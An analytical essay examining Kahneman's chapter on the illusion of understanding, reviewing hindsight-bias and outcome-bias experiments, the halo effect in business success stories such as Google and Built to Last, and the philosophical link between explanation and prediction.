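# Kahneman's illusion of understanding: how stories about the past make the future look predictable

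## Kahneman's argument, from the Google story to false predictability

The illusion of understanding is people's belief that they understand why past events happened better than they do, which makes the future seem knowable too. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), a Princeton psychologist who received the 2002 Nobel Prize in Economics for research on judgment and decision making with Amos Tversky. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman argues that quick, intuitive thinking serves people well most of the time but also leads them into systematic errors. The third of the book's five parts is about overconfidence, people's tendency to believe they know more than they do and to underrate the role of chance. In the first chapter of that part, "The Illusion of Understanding" (Chapter 19), Kahneman traces some of this overconfidence to the way people explain the past. They turn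 events into stories, mistake a coherent story for an understanding of what happened, and conclude that they could also foresee what is coming.

### System 1, WYSIATI and the halo effect

System 1 is Kahneman's name for thinking that is automatic and quick, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, such as hearing anger in a voice or finishing the phrase "bread and ...". System 2 is slow and effortful thinking, which most people need to multiply 17 by 24. Neither is a part of the brain. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, a talk he gave a few months before the book came out, Kahneman (2011) called the two systems fictitious characters and admitted that the device was losing him friends among psychologists. He kept it because people remember a character's habits more easily than a list of processes. System 1 settles on one coherent reading of whatever is at hand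 and drops the alternatives without the person noticing, and this is the habit that matters for chapter 19. For example, someone who has been reading about streams and fishing takes "bank" to mean the side of a river and doesn't think of the financial kind.

WYSIATI, short for "what you see is all there is", means judging from the information at hand as if nothing were missing. Kahneman demonstrates it by asking whether a woman called Mindik, who is intelligent and strong, will be a good leader. He expects readers to answer yes at once, without asking what else they would need to know, even though the next two adjectives might have been "corrupt" and "cruel".

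The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression influence judgments of separate traits. A guest who finds Joan pleasant at a party tends to assume that she also gives generously to charity, though her manners are little evidence of that. With companies, the general impression usually comes from their success or failure. Kahneman said in an interview with Gallup that people who are failing look inept, and people who are succeeding look strong and competent.

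### Taleb's narrative fallacy

Kahneman begins the chapter with an idea he credits to Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about chance. In chapter 6 of *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb defines the narrative fallacy as people's limited ability to look at a sequence of facts without adding an explanation or forcing a link between them. He accepts that explanations bind facts together and make them easier to remember, but he sees a problem when they increase the impression of understanding. One of his examples comes from December 2003, when Bloomberg News reported at 13:01 that US Treasury bonds were rising because the capture of Saddam Hussein might not curb terrorism. Half an hour later the bonds were falling, and Bloomberg's new headline attributed the fall to the same capture, which could not explain either movement because it fit both equally well.

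Taleb thinks this comes from the nature of information as much as from psychology. Facts take effort to obtain, store and retrieve, and a pattern takes up less room than the facts it replaces. He borrows an example from the novelist E. M. Forster. "The king died and the queen died" reports two events. Adding that the queen died of grief gives the sentence more information but makes it easier to remember, because the two events become one. Summarising imposes order, so the world looks less random in the summary than it was. It also leaves out the rare, consequential surprises that Taleb calls Black Swans.

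Kahneman also says people find a story compelling when it is simple and concrete, attributes results more to talent, stupidity and intention than to luck, and focuses on a few striking events that happened rather than the countless events that didn't. He cites Taleb's book for this list but no experiment, so it is best read as an informed observation about popular explanations. His main example has all four features.

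### How Google succeeded

Kahneman tells the story of Google in a deliberately bland way. Two graduate students at Stanford find a better way to search the internet. They raise money, start a company and make a series of decisions that work out well, and within a few years the company is among the most valuable in America. A year after founding it, they were willing to sell for less than $1 million, but the buyer thought the price was too high. A fuller version would include the competitors, who would look slow and blind. Kahneman says it would leave readers feeling that they knew why Google succeeded and had learned something about what makes businesses succeed in general.

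He thinks that feeling is largely illusory because of what the story has to leave out. A great many events could have changed the outcome, such as a rival's invention or a sensible decision that happened to go wrong. Nobody recounts them because they did not occur, and people are poor at giving weight to non-events. The events that did occur were often choices, which draws attention to the founders' skill. Because every important choice turned out well, the founders seem to have had almost flawless foresight, and the halo effect then makes them look invincible.

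A hypothetical example shows how a perfect record can mislead. Suppose a hundred young companies with equally capable founders must each make ten critical decisions, and each decision has an independent 80% chance of turning out well. The chance that all ten turn out well is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so about eleven companies will end up with perfect records. Journalists will write about those eleven, and a reader who sees only their records can't tell that the founders of the other 89 were just as capable.

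Although the story includes luck in the failed sale, Kahneman thinks that mentioning this single lucky incident makes it easier to underestimate all the other ways luck affected the result. He does not explain why, but WYSIATI suggests that a listener who has heard about one piece of luck feels that luck has been accounted for and does not look for more.

The history of the failed sale supports Kahneman's argument, but it also shows that he simplified the story. His source is Weintraub (2010), *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999*, a short article in *Fortune*. According to Weintraub, the investor Vinod Khosla persuaded Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to sell to the search company Excite for $1 million, but Excite's chief executive, George Bell, refused both that price and a reduced one of $750,000. Weintraub does not say why. Bell later told the Internet History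 Podcast that the price had been acceptable and that the deal fell apart because Page insisted on replacing all of Excite's search technology with Google's. The journalist Steven Levy has written that Bell worried that such a good search engine would lead users to leave Excite's site at once, which Bell dismisses as "baloney". In *Fireside Chat with Google Co-Founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page*, Khosla placed the episode in about 1997. According to MediaPost's *Google's Future Through The Eyes Of Page And Brin*, a report on Khosla's conversation with the founders, the two sides did disagree on price, with Excite wanting to pay $350,000 and the founders thinking Google was worth $1 million. All these people were recalling the talks years later, knowing what Google had become, and Bell has an obvious interest in a version in which his refusal was reasonable.

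Other companies besides Excite could also have bought the technology. An EBSCO reference article on the founders reports that in 1998 they tried to sell their ranking method to AltaVista for $1 million, planning to return to their studies, but AltaVista, Yahoo and others turned them down. Then a Stanford professor introduced them to Andy Bechtolsheim, a founder of Sun Microsystems, who gave them $100,000. Kahneman's story has one lucky break, but there were several lucky refusals and at least one lucky introduction. It is less clear that all of these were luck, because if Bell's memory is accurate, the sale to Excite failed over terms that Page himself had set.

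### The rafter

Kahneman compares following the Google story to watching a skilled rafter go down rapids. Both are thrilling because disaster is always close, and the hero keeps avoiding it. But the rafter has gone down rapids hundreds of times and has learned to read the water, see obstacles coming and make the small adjustments of posture that keep him upright. Nobody gets hundreds of attempts at building a giant company, so it is harder to learn to avoid hidden dangers such as a brilliant innovation by a competitor.

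The comparison rests on a view of expertise that Kahneman sets out in the book's introduction, following Herbert Simon's studies of chess masters. After thousands of hours of practice, a master recognises familiar elements in a new position, and good moves come to mind without effort. Such intuition is trustworthy because experience has trained it. The rafter's past runs are therefore good evidence that he will get down the next rapids. A founder's one great success is much weaker evidence about how the next company will do, and weaker still for an onlooker who wants to copy the founder. Kahneman grants that Google's rise took a great deal of skill, but argues that luck played a larger part in the events than in the stories told about them, and that the more luck was involved, the less there is to learn.

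### Why it helps to know little

Kahneman holds that a coherent story is easier to build when one knows less, because there are fewer pieces to fit together. On his account, people's confidence in a story depends on its coherence and much less on the amount of evidence behind it. The failed sale is a small example, since Kahneman's one-sentence account of it is neater than any account drawn from the recollections of the people involved.

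Kahneman had noticed the effect in his own marking as a young professor. He used to mark each student's exam booklet from beginning to end, and the marks within a booklet were strikingly similar. He suspected that he was giving students the benefit of the doubt on later essays when their first was good, so he began to mark everyone's first answer before going on to anyone's second. The same student now often did well on one question and badly on another, and Kahneman felt less sure of his marks. He took this as a sign that the new procedure was better, because his earlier confidence had rested on a spurious consistency.

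Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested the idea with legal disputes. In one, a union representative refused to move his talks with a drug store's employees to a back room, was handcuffed for trespassing, and sued the store for false arrest. All participants read the same background. Some then saw only one side's argument, while others, called jurors, saw both. The lawyers' arguments added no facts. Participants who saw one side knew they were missing the other and could easily have worked it out, but they did not allow for it enough. Asked to predict how many jurors would favour the plaintiff, they leaned towards the side they had seen, and they were more confident than participants who had seen both sides, though generally less accurate.

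However, more information can also raise confidence. In the four experiments of *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002), people heard one side of a dispute and then the other, and a weak reply often made them more confident in the first side. This was more likely when the first case was stronger. Perhaps people can easily fit a weak objection into a story they already believe. Kahneman's claim then holds best when the missing facts would be hard to reconcile with the story, as many facts left out of accounts of a company's rise probably are.

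### The argument in five premises

Kahneman presents this argument through a series of examples and comments. It can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **People build the best story they can from the information they have.** To test this, researchers must withhold something relevant and see whether people allow for the gap. Brenner and colleagues did so, and found that people allow for too little, although a legal dispute is a much smaller thing to explain than the rise of a company.
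2. **Knowing the outcome shapes the story.** Here the evidence has to come from comparing people who know how an event ended with people who do not, or from comparing what people remember having believed with what they wrote down at the time. Experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened, take both forms.
3. **People mistake the coherence of a story for understanding.** Showing that people feel they understand is easy. Showing that they are mistaken takes some independent measure of understanding, and Kahneman's is whether the explanation would have made the event predictable in advance. An experimenter could also make a story more coherent without adding to the facts, and check whether confidence rises while accuracy stays where it was.
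4. **Understanding the past seems to imply a knowable future.** This calls for an experiment that runs from explanation to forecast: give one group a satisfying account of a past event and another group the bare facts, then ask both what will happen next and how sure they are.
5. **So people are overconfident about the future.** The evidence is a set of forecasts with probabilities attached, which someone later scores. If events that a person called 80% likely happen only 60% of the time, that person is overconfident.

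Of these, overconfidence has the broadest support. In a volume that Kahneman helped edit, Griffin and Tversky write that one of the major findings of research on judgment is that people are often more confident than the facts warrant. But this finding cannot show that stories about the past cause overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed a simpler mechanism, in which people rely more on reasons for the answer they have chosen than on reasons against it. That is close to Kahneman's account of System 1, but it would make people overconfident even about a quiz question that has nothing to do with the past.

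The step from past to future is harder to support. Taleb recounts an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that comes close to testing it. Respondents rated a flood somewhere in America that kills more than a thousand people as less likely than an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. This is impossible, because every flood of the second kind is also one of the first. Naming a cause made the future disaster easier to believe in, so a good causal story can raise a forecast. The experiment doesn't show whether a good story about a past event also raises forecasts of what comes next, as Kahneman's argument requires. That inference doesn't follow logically, since a geologist may know exactly why one hillside gave way last winter and still be unable to say which will go next.

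## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in experiments

Kahneman argues that knowing how an event ended changes the story people tell about it. Psychologists have tested this claim far more than the rest of his argument. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), reports that more than 800 scholarly papers on the bias existed by 2012. The term "hindsight bias" covers three separate effects, and people often confuse all three with outcome bias.

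A prison escape shows how three forms of hindsight bias differ. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) describes Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer serving a life sentence in Oregon. Bowles had been a model prisoner, so the warden let him out on an overnight pass, and he ran away. A newspaper wrote that Bowles's record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. If the warden had put the chance of escape at 5% but later remembered putting it at 20%, his memory would have shifted towards the outcome. Someone who thinks that a man like Bowles was bound to run sees the escape as inevitable, and someone who thinks "I would have known" sees it as foreseeable. These last two judgments can differ, since a hidden crack in an axle may make an accident inevitable without making it foreseeable.

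People can show outcome bias even when they judge the odds correctly. A critic could agree that the chance of escape was 5% and that this risk was worth taking, yet still call the warden's decision bad because Bowles escaped.

In a memory design, people write down a forecast before the outcome is known and later try to recall it, and researchers compare the recollection with the original. In a hypothetical design, people who know the outcome try to answer as if they didn't, and researchers compare their answers with those of a group that doesn't know it. Only the memory design compares people with their own earlier forecasts.

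### Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow

Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth ran the first memory study in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports that Israeli students estimated the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to write down their original probabilities from memory, reconstructing any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

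For events they believed had happened, 74% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is too close to an even split to mean much. The bias for events they believed had happened was more common after three to six months (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%), though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to a line the researchers fitted to the median answers, students who had originally called an event 50% likely remembered saying a little over 70% if they thought it had happened, and a little under 40% if they thought it had not.

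Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred. Going by the forecasts they remembered, hardly any of the events they had called unlikely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that this could hinder learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance, but remembers saying 50%, may resolve to prepare for 50% events in future. The next 30% event will then surprise them again. This would explain how seeing the past as predictable makes people overconfident about the future, as Kahneman's argument requires, but the researchers were speculating and did not test the idea.

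### The British and the Gurkhas

Fischhoff gave participants a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read a different ending as well: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace treaty, or a stalemate without one. The British won, so three of the endings were false. Everyone then judged how likely each outcome had been.

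Whichever ending people read, they judged it more likely than the uninformed group did. Fischhoff reports that knowing an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds, enough to turn a one-in-three chance into an even one. Knowing the ending also changed how important readers found the facts in the passage. Uninformed readers paid little attention to a remark that British troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold, but readers who believed the Gurkhas had won found it highly relevant. One of these readers justified her judgment by noting that the British had also lost the War of 1812. This is close to Taleb's narrative fallacy, except that here readers used the same facts to explain several different endings.

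In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked informed readers to answer as if they didn't know the ending. In a third, he asked them to guess the answers of people who didn't know it. Both times, knowing the ending still shifted their answers towards it, and they did not seem to realise how much it had influenced them.

### The Duluth flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, applied the idea to negligence law, under which jurors are supposed to judge a precaution by what the defendant knew at the time. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. Hiring a bridge operator for the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year and prevent a flood costing $1 million, so this was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting and decided whether to hire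 the operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial, held after the city had decided not to hire anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery.

At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have gone. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable. Kahneman's figures for this study, 24% and 56%, are correct, but the 56% comes from the group that heard the warning.

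The groups were small, so by a rough calculation the true effect of hindsight could be anywhere between about 11 and 54 percentage points, and the study could have missed a 20-point drop in liability from the warning. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that students might have first decided who should pay, and then chosen a probability above or below 10% to match. If so, some of the effect was outcome bias. The experiment also doesn't establish which group judged the risk correctly, since people at a planning meeting may underrate a disaster that hasn't happened.

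### Outcome bias on its own

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey separated the two biases in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In five studies, they described medical decisions and monetary gambles to undergraduates, who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. One case was a surgeon's decision to operate despite a stated risk of death. Students rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when it turned out well. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment online in 2023, with 692 participants, and found outcome bias again.

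When people are told the risk in advance, hindsight can do little to distort their estimate of it. The result is therefore relevant to the halo that success gives a company's founders. People may think better of a decision because it worked, even when they know exactly how risky it was.

### How well hindsight bias replicates

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked readers to ignore the ending. With 890 participants, it found an average difference between groups of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all the comparisons in that study gave an effect of d = 0.12.

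The abstract of the Brazilian study gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for that pooled effect. This looks like a misprint, because such an interval should be centered close to the estimate, and this one is centered on 0.22. If a minus sign is missing before 0.07, the result is compatible with no effect. Even the upper limit is well below the effect Chen and colleagues found.

FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's study. The two failures, the Brazilian study and Pinto (2024), are probably the same project. Both extended the experiment to depressive symptoms, and Pinto's main result is reported almost word for word as in the Brazilian abstract. It is therefore safer to count one clear success and one failure.

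Other studies have also found hindsight bias. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 students short descriptions of experiments with two possible results. Students who saw the actual result rated it 58.9% likely on average, against 49.8% for those who did not. The effect also appeared when the same students answered first without the result and then with it. So the bias is real, but its size varies a good deal, and Fischhoff's historical passages may not produce it reliably everywhere.

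Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) that comes closer to testing Kahneman's claim that stories about the past make the future look predictable. Participants read about scientific studies, such as one in which researchers inject a female rat with a mother rat's blood to see whether it behaves maternally. Some were told the first result and judged how likely it was to happen again. Others made the same judgment after being asked to imagine that result, so both groups had the same facts. Those who believed the result had really occurred were more confident that it would recur. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the effect in the new study was d = 0.40 among 608 participants. Knowing an outcome did raise forecasts in this experiment, but participants were only forecasting whether the same outcome would happen again.

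### When outcomes become less foreseeable

The three forms of hindsight bias do not always vary together. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, asked 46 younger and 45 older adults to imagine 16 everyday situations that each ended well or badly. Participants rated how foreseeable and inevitable the ending was, before and after hearing it. They also predicted how well things would turn out and later tried to recall their predictions.

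After hearing the ending, people rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable on scales from 0 to 100. Yet they remembered their own predictions as 7.2 points closer to what had happened than they really were. This memory error was larger in older adults, but the other two effects were similar in both age groups.

Groß and Bayen think participants had trouble explaining the endings because the scenarios gave no reasons for them. That fits the research Roese and Vohs review, in which the better people can explain an outcome, the more inevitable it tends to seem. Kahneman's argument relies on this kind of hindsight, which depends on having a story. It should be strong for the rise of a famous company, which has many explanations, and weak for a spoiled birthday cake. Groß and Bayen did not vary the explanations, so their study suggests this but does not prove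 it.

### When hindsight is rational

Some changes of mind after an outcome are justified, as Fischhoff and Beyth pointed out. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue, replacing each ball, and then draws a fifth that is blue. Before the fifth draw, the best estimate of the chance of blue was 50%. Afterwards it should be higher, and if every mix was equally likely at the start, it should be 4/7, or about 57%.

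In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2019) extends this into a general defence of hindsight bias. He considers someone who judges how strongly another person's evidence supported a conclusion, and then learns that the conclusion was true. He gives two reasons why the person judging should then rate the evidence as stronger.

First, outsiders rarely know everything that the people involved knew. A railway employee has years of observations that a briefing can't convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment is some reason to think the employee had evidence of danger. The law article *Finding Error* applies similar reasoning to defendants who were in a position to know about a risk and now have a motive to keep quiet.

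Hedden's other reason applies even when the outsider has all the evidence, because it can be hard to tell what evidence supports. He imagines someone who has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has forgotten one step of the statistics. Depending on how that step is done, an exposed person's chance of cancer comes out as 99.9% or 0.1%. If the forgetful person then learns that someone exposed did get cancer, they should think the 99.9% calculation more likely to be right. Jurors and historians face similar doubts about what their evidence supports, though a perfect reasoner might never do so.

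The same reasoning can apply to one's own past opinions. People are often unsure exactly how confident they were, and if their opinions tend to track the truth, the outcome is a clue. Let p be the probability that someone gave an event, and suppose that they no longer know what p was. Suppose also that their forecasts were well calibrated, so that events they gave a probability of p happened with probability p. After the event happens, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the higher values of p, and the best estimate becomes

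E(p | event) = E(p²) / E(p) = E(p) + Var(p) / E(p).

E(p) is the estimate before the outcome was known, and Var(p) is the variance, which measures the person's uncertainty about p. If p was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the estimate rises from 60% to 61.7%, a shift of 1.7 points. If p was equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the estimate rises from 50% to 68%, a shift of 18 points. If the person has the forecast in writing, the variance and the shift are both zero.

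The outcome cannot change the number you gave, but if you have forgotten that number and have to estimate it, the outcome is a legitimate clue. However, this does not explain the Nixon results well. In the 0.2-or-0.8 example, p was 0.8 in four out of five cases in which the event happened and 0.2 in the fifth, an average of 0.68. People who used outcomes correctly would therefore not overestimate their old forecasts on average. Fischhoff and Beyth had the written forecasts, and most students overestimated theirs for events that happened. The students might have done so because they thought their forecasts had been better calibrated than they were, but that would itself be a kind of overconfidence.

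The defence works better for Duluth, although Hedden's first reason has little force there because students at the trial heard nearly the same evidence as students at the meeting. A student might reasonably have been unsure whether that evidence implied a 2% or a 14% yearly chance of a flood. By the same formula, news of a flood would raise the estimate from 8% to 12.5%, which is above the 10% threshold and so changes the verdict. The difference between the two groups is therefore not enough to show that the jurors were irrational. It still matters for fairness, because the city had to decide without knowing that a flood would happen.

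Hedden calls his defence partial. People can shift their judgments further than the evidence warrants, or shift them because they want the world to be orderly or to feel clever. But he warns that trying to remove hindsight bias may sometimes make judgments worse. For Kahneman's purposes, hindsight counts as an illusion when the shift is larger than the outcome justifies, and few experiments without written forecasts can measure that.

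### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of work since his first experiments, that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. Salmen and colleagues explained the bias to all their participants beforehand, and the participants still showed it. In *I Knew It All Along* (2022), Conklin is more hopeful about instructions to jurors and reports promising results from one.

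Asking people to consider the opposite has worked better. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that the bias shrank when people thought about how they would have explained a different result. In a later study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then judged how likely it had been. Those who first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias, but still some. The judge in the Duluth experiment gave a similar instruction, but it only required the students to imagine other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that this is why it failed, since people in the successful studies had to state reasons or list supporting facts.

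Listing more alternative outcomes is not always better, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was plausible. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend stopping at two or three.

Salmen and colleagues had students rate a result with the answer in front of them, then immediately showed them the same description without the answer and asked again. The average rating fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, about what uninformed students had said. Two weeks later, the students who had been asked again averaged 54.2%, while those who had last answered with the result in view averaged 63.2%. People who know an outcome can evidently recover their earlier perspective, at least for short descriptions of unfamiliar experiments.

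Fischhoff's early advice was to avoid relying on memory. He suggested disguising a case like the Bowles pass and asking other wardens, who did not know the outcome, what they would have done. He also recommended keeping written forecasts with the reasons for them. A written forecast shows what someone expected, but not whether the outcome was inevitable, and a person who reads it later may still think the signs were there all along.

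## What a success story can teach

Business writers seldom have written forecasts to work from. They usually start from a company's results and ask people who already know those results what the company did to earn them. Kahneman illustrates the problem with an imaginary chief executive. While the company thrives, other executives call its leader flexible, methodical and decisive. A year later the company is in trouble, and they call the same person confused, rigid and authoritarian. The company's failure makes its leader look rigid, and people then mistake that rigidity for the cause of the failure.

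### The halo effect in business

Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of strategy in Lausanne, makes this argument in *The Halo Effect*. A shorter version, *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (2007), discusses the computer maker Dell, which topped *Fortune*'s list of admired companies in 2005. Two years later its results had slumped, and commentators blamed complacency, hubris and reluctance to change. Yet Dell had moved into printers, storage and televisions and had kept finding ways to cut costs, which does not suggest complacency. Rosenzweig thinks the main change was that rivals such as Hewlett-Packard had improved. That explanation also came after the fact, but readers can check a rival's market share without relying on opinions of Dell.

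Barry Staw tested the effect in experiments on group performance, which he described in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (1974). As Rosenzweig summarises it, Staw told some groups they had done well and others they had done badly, although all had done about equally well. Members who were told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating.

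Some of that shift may be reasonable. If cohesive groups generally do better, a good result is some evidence of cohesion, much as Hedden argues in defence of hindsight. But a researcher who uses such descriptions to explain the result is reasoning in a circle, because knowledge of the result has already shaped the descriptions.

Rosenzweig finds this circularity in *Built to Last* (1994), a bestseller by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras of Stanford. They chose 18 "visionary" companies with long records of success and paired each with a respectable competitor, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas. This was an improvement on *In Search of Excellence* (1982), which covered only successful companies and so could not show whether unsuccessful ones did the same things. Collins and Porras then read more than 100 books and 3,000 documents, and concluded that visionary companies had a strong ideology,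 a strong culture and audacious goals.

Much of this material came from journalists and managers who knew which companies had succeeded. Reading more of it would not have corrected the bias, because a large sample tends to cancel out random errors but not errors in the same direction. Rosenzweig has more confidence in facts on the public record, such as how often a company replaced its top managers.

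### How much a chief executive matters

Kahneman accepts that chief executives affect results. He puts the correlation between their quality and their company's success at 0.30, which he calls a very generous estimate. At that correlation, he says, the better chief executive will lead the more successful company in about 60% of pairs of similar companies. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if quality and success are normally distributed.

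Let X be the difference in quality between the two executives and Y the difference in success between their companies, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is still ρ = 0.30, so

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z stands for everything else that affects success and is independent of X. On a graph with X and Z as its axes, the pairs form a round cloud, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. The better executive leads the more successful company wherever X and Y have the same sign. Those directions form two wedges, each with an angle of π − arccos ρ. Their share of the full circle is

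P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For ρ = 0.30 this gives 0.5 + 0.097, or 59.7%.

That is an average over all pairs, including many in which the two executives are almost equally good. Kahneman's own correlation implies that if a chief executive is 2 standard deviations above average, the company's expected success is 0.6 standard deviations above average, and it has about a 74% chance of beating the typical company. This contradicts his claim that even someone who knew for certain that a chief executive was brilliant could not predict the company's performance much better than by flipping a coin.

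### Regression to the mean

When luck contributes to results, extreme results tend to be followed by less extreme ones, which is called regression to the mean. Suppose companies' results in two successive periods correlate at 0.30. Companies that were a given number of standard deviations above or below average in the first period should then, as a group, be 0.30 times as far from it in the second. The gap between a group 1 standard deviation above average and a group 1 below should therefore shrink from 2 standard deviations to 0.6.

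The gap can shrink without anyone becoming complacent, but Kahneman goes too far when he says that looking for such causes is the wrong way to think about it. The correlation determines how much the gap should shrink, but it doesn't explain why the correlation is low. One reason is luck. Another, according to Rosenzweig, is that a company's success spurs its rivals to improve. The retailer Kmart improved its inventory management during the 1990s but still went bankrupt in 2002, because Wal-Mart and Target had improved faster.

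The *Built to Last* study ended in 1990. LeCompte's *A Few Notes on The Halo Effect* gives the later results from Rosenzweig's book. Over the next five years, only 8 of 17 visionary companies beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and only 5 became more profitable. Over ten years, 6 of 16 beat the index. Twelve of the comparison companies did better than their visionary counterparts. Regression to the mean predicts a smaller gap, not a reversed one, but if there were 17 pairs, each decided by a coin toss, the comparison companies would win 12 or more about 7% of the time.

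Kahneman reports that the gap in profits and stock returns shrank to almost nothing. But the actuary Mary Pat Campbell followed up the same companies and found a large gap in survival. In *Business Classics Follow-Up* (2025), she reports that all 18 visionary companies still existed in 2014, at least in large part, while only 9 of the 18 comparison companies still had publicly traded shares. If nine of the 36 had disappeared at random, the chance that all nine would be comparison companies is about 1 in 2,000. A takeover isn't necessarily a failure, and perhaps the visionary companies were too large to buy. Even so, the original ranking carried some information about how the companies would fare over the next two decades.

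The evidence on admired companies is also mixed. Kahneman cites a study in which the companies rated worst in *Fortune*'s survey went on to earn much higher stock returns than the most admired ones. But CXO Advisory, an investment research site, describes a study of the lists from 1983 to 2004 in which the most admired companies returned about 17.7% a year, against 13.0% for the S&P 500. The studies could both be right, since one compared admired companies with the worst-rated ones and the other compared them with the S&P 500, but the second gives no reason to think that admired companies are bound to disappoint investors.

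In *What About Companies that Stumble*, Collins replies that a company's later decline does not refute the principles. He argues that if healthy people fall ill after they stop sleeping and exercising, sleep and exercise are still good for them. He also points to IBM, which was struggling when the book appeared and had recovered ten years later.

Collins is right that a decline alone proves little, and Rosenzweig agrees that some regression was to be expected. But researchers can measure sleep without knowing who is ill. To defend the principles in the same way, someone would have to measure whether a company was still following them before knowing how it had performed. Otherwise Collins can say that any company that falls must have stopped following them. A reviewer of his later book on corporate decline similarly observes in strategy+business that the same sustained effort can be called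 persistent or obstinate, depending on how it turns out.

### Are the patterns only mirages?

Kahneman warns readers to be suspicious of highly consistent patterns in comparisons of successful and less successful companies, because "in the presence of randomness, regular patterns can only be mirages". Taken literally, this contradicts his own figure. If better executives lead the more successful company 60% of the time, that is a regular pattern in the presence of randomness, though it is hard to see in a small sample. In 18 random pairs, the better executive would lead the more successful company about 11 times on average, compared with 9 by chance alone. A researcher would need roughly 200 pairs to have a good chance of telling 60% from 50%.

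His warning makes more sense if he means patterns that are too consistent. Suppose the companies in each pair differ in success by 2 standard deviations. If the correlation between success and the quality of the executive is 0.30, the more successful company has the better executive about 67% of the time. The chance of this happening in all 18 pairs is 0.67^18, or less than 1 in 1,000. So if every winner seems to have had the better leader, the halo effect is a more likely explanation than leadership.

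### Does a good explanation have to predict?

In his case against success stories, Kahneman accepts an explanation of an event only if it would have let people predict the event. He thinks no story of Google's success can meet this standard.

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed a similar standard in 1948. They held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular circumstances. The deduction that explains where a cannonball landed would have predicted the landing spot if someone had made the deduction before the shot. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis, because it gives explanation and prediction the same structure. Hempel later allowed statistical laws too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he required them to make the event highly probable.

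Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* reviews the examples Michael Scriven used to attack the thesis. Historians and evolutionary biologists explain how a war began or a species arose without being able to derive the event from laws. Scriven's best-known case is a mayor who develops paresis, a brain disease that only syphilis causes. Untreated syphilis explains the mayor's illness, but few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the infection would have predicted that the mayor would not develop it.

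Prediction without explanation is also possible. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but it doesn't explain the rain.

In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Heather Douglas agrees that the symmetry thesis is too strict, but thinks philosophers overreacted when they stopped connecting explanation with prediction. In her view, an explanation should help people make new predictions that they can use to test it, even if it could not have predicted the event it explains. Evolutionary theory could not have predicted human beings, but it does predict that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus*. Rudyard Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots doesn't help anyone make predictions about other animals. Douglas also cites J. D. Trout's argument that the feeling of understanding can come entirely from hindsight and overconfidence, so it is no substitute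 for testing.

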